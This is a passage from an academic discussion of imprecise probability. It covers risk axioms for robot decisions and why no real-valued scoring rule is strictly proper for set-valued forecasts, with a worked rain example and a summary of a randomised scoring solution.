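Finally, Majumdar and Pavone intend their axioms to govern the robot's own decisions and introduce the regulator only to explain them. Applying the axioms to those decisions requires a further argument, because the deposit concerns only what a regulator should charge. Constant additivity follows almost by definition for a deposit, as it does in finance, but not for a robot that compares actions.

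### Scoring imprecise forecasts

If a reasoner reports its beliefs to others, its designers will want to reward accurate reports. A *scoring rule* gives a forecast a number once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if forecasters always expect a higher score from reporting what they believe than from reporting anything else. For a forecast q of the chance of rain, one such score is 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% expects the highest score from reporting 60%.

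No real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that are sets of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace this result to Seidenfeld and colleagues (2012), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015), and Schoenfield (2017).

To see the difficulty, suppose a cautious forecaster follows maxmin and believes that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Suppose also that we extend the score above to accept intervals too.

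1. Reporting exactly 50% earns 0.75 whether or not it rains, so its worst-case expected score is 0.75.
2. Someone who believes that the chance is exactly 50% also expects 0.75 from that report. A strictly proper score must give this person a lower expected score for reporting the interval.
3. The cautious forecaster's set includes a 50% chance, so reporting the interval has a worst-case expected score below 0.75.

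The cautious forecaster therefore does better by hiding the uncertainty. Other smooth scores have the same problem, because the forecaster can report whichever distribution in the set has the lowest attainable expected score. By contrast, a forecaster who prefers one report to another only when its expected score is better under every distribution in the set may be unable to rank two reports. Singh and colleagues see this indecision as a key reason for the earlier impossibility results.

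Singh and colleagues respond by including the forecast's user, who has some rule for turning a set of probabilities into a decision, such as averaging its members or taking the worst case. If the forecaster knew the rule, they could tailor the report to it. The user therefore reveals only the probability of using each rule, and the score depends on which rule is drawn. Singh and colleagues prove that such a randomised score can be strictly proper. They count two sets as the same report if their convex hulls are equal, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to reveal whether a set is convex.

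The forecaster's report of 50% is their best response to one particular bet, not a summary of what they believe. They would value a bet that pays 1 if it rains at 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't at 0.3, while someone who believed the chance of rain was exactly 50% would value both at 0.5. Anyone who used the report to price the second bet would therefore pay more for it than the forecaster would. Someone who favours a single probability might take the impossibility result as an argument for additivity, on the grounds that reasoners should have only beliefs that a score can reward, but this would overlook the difference between the report and the belief.
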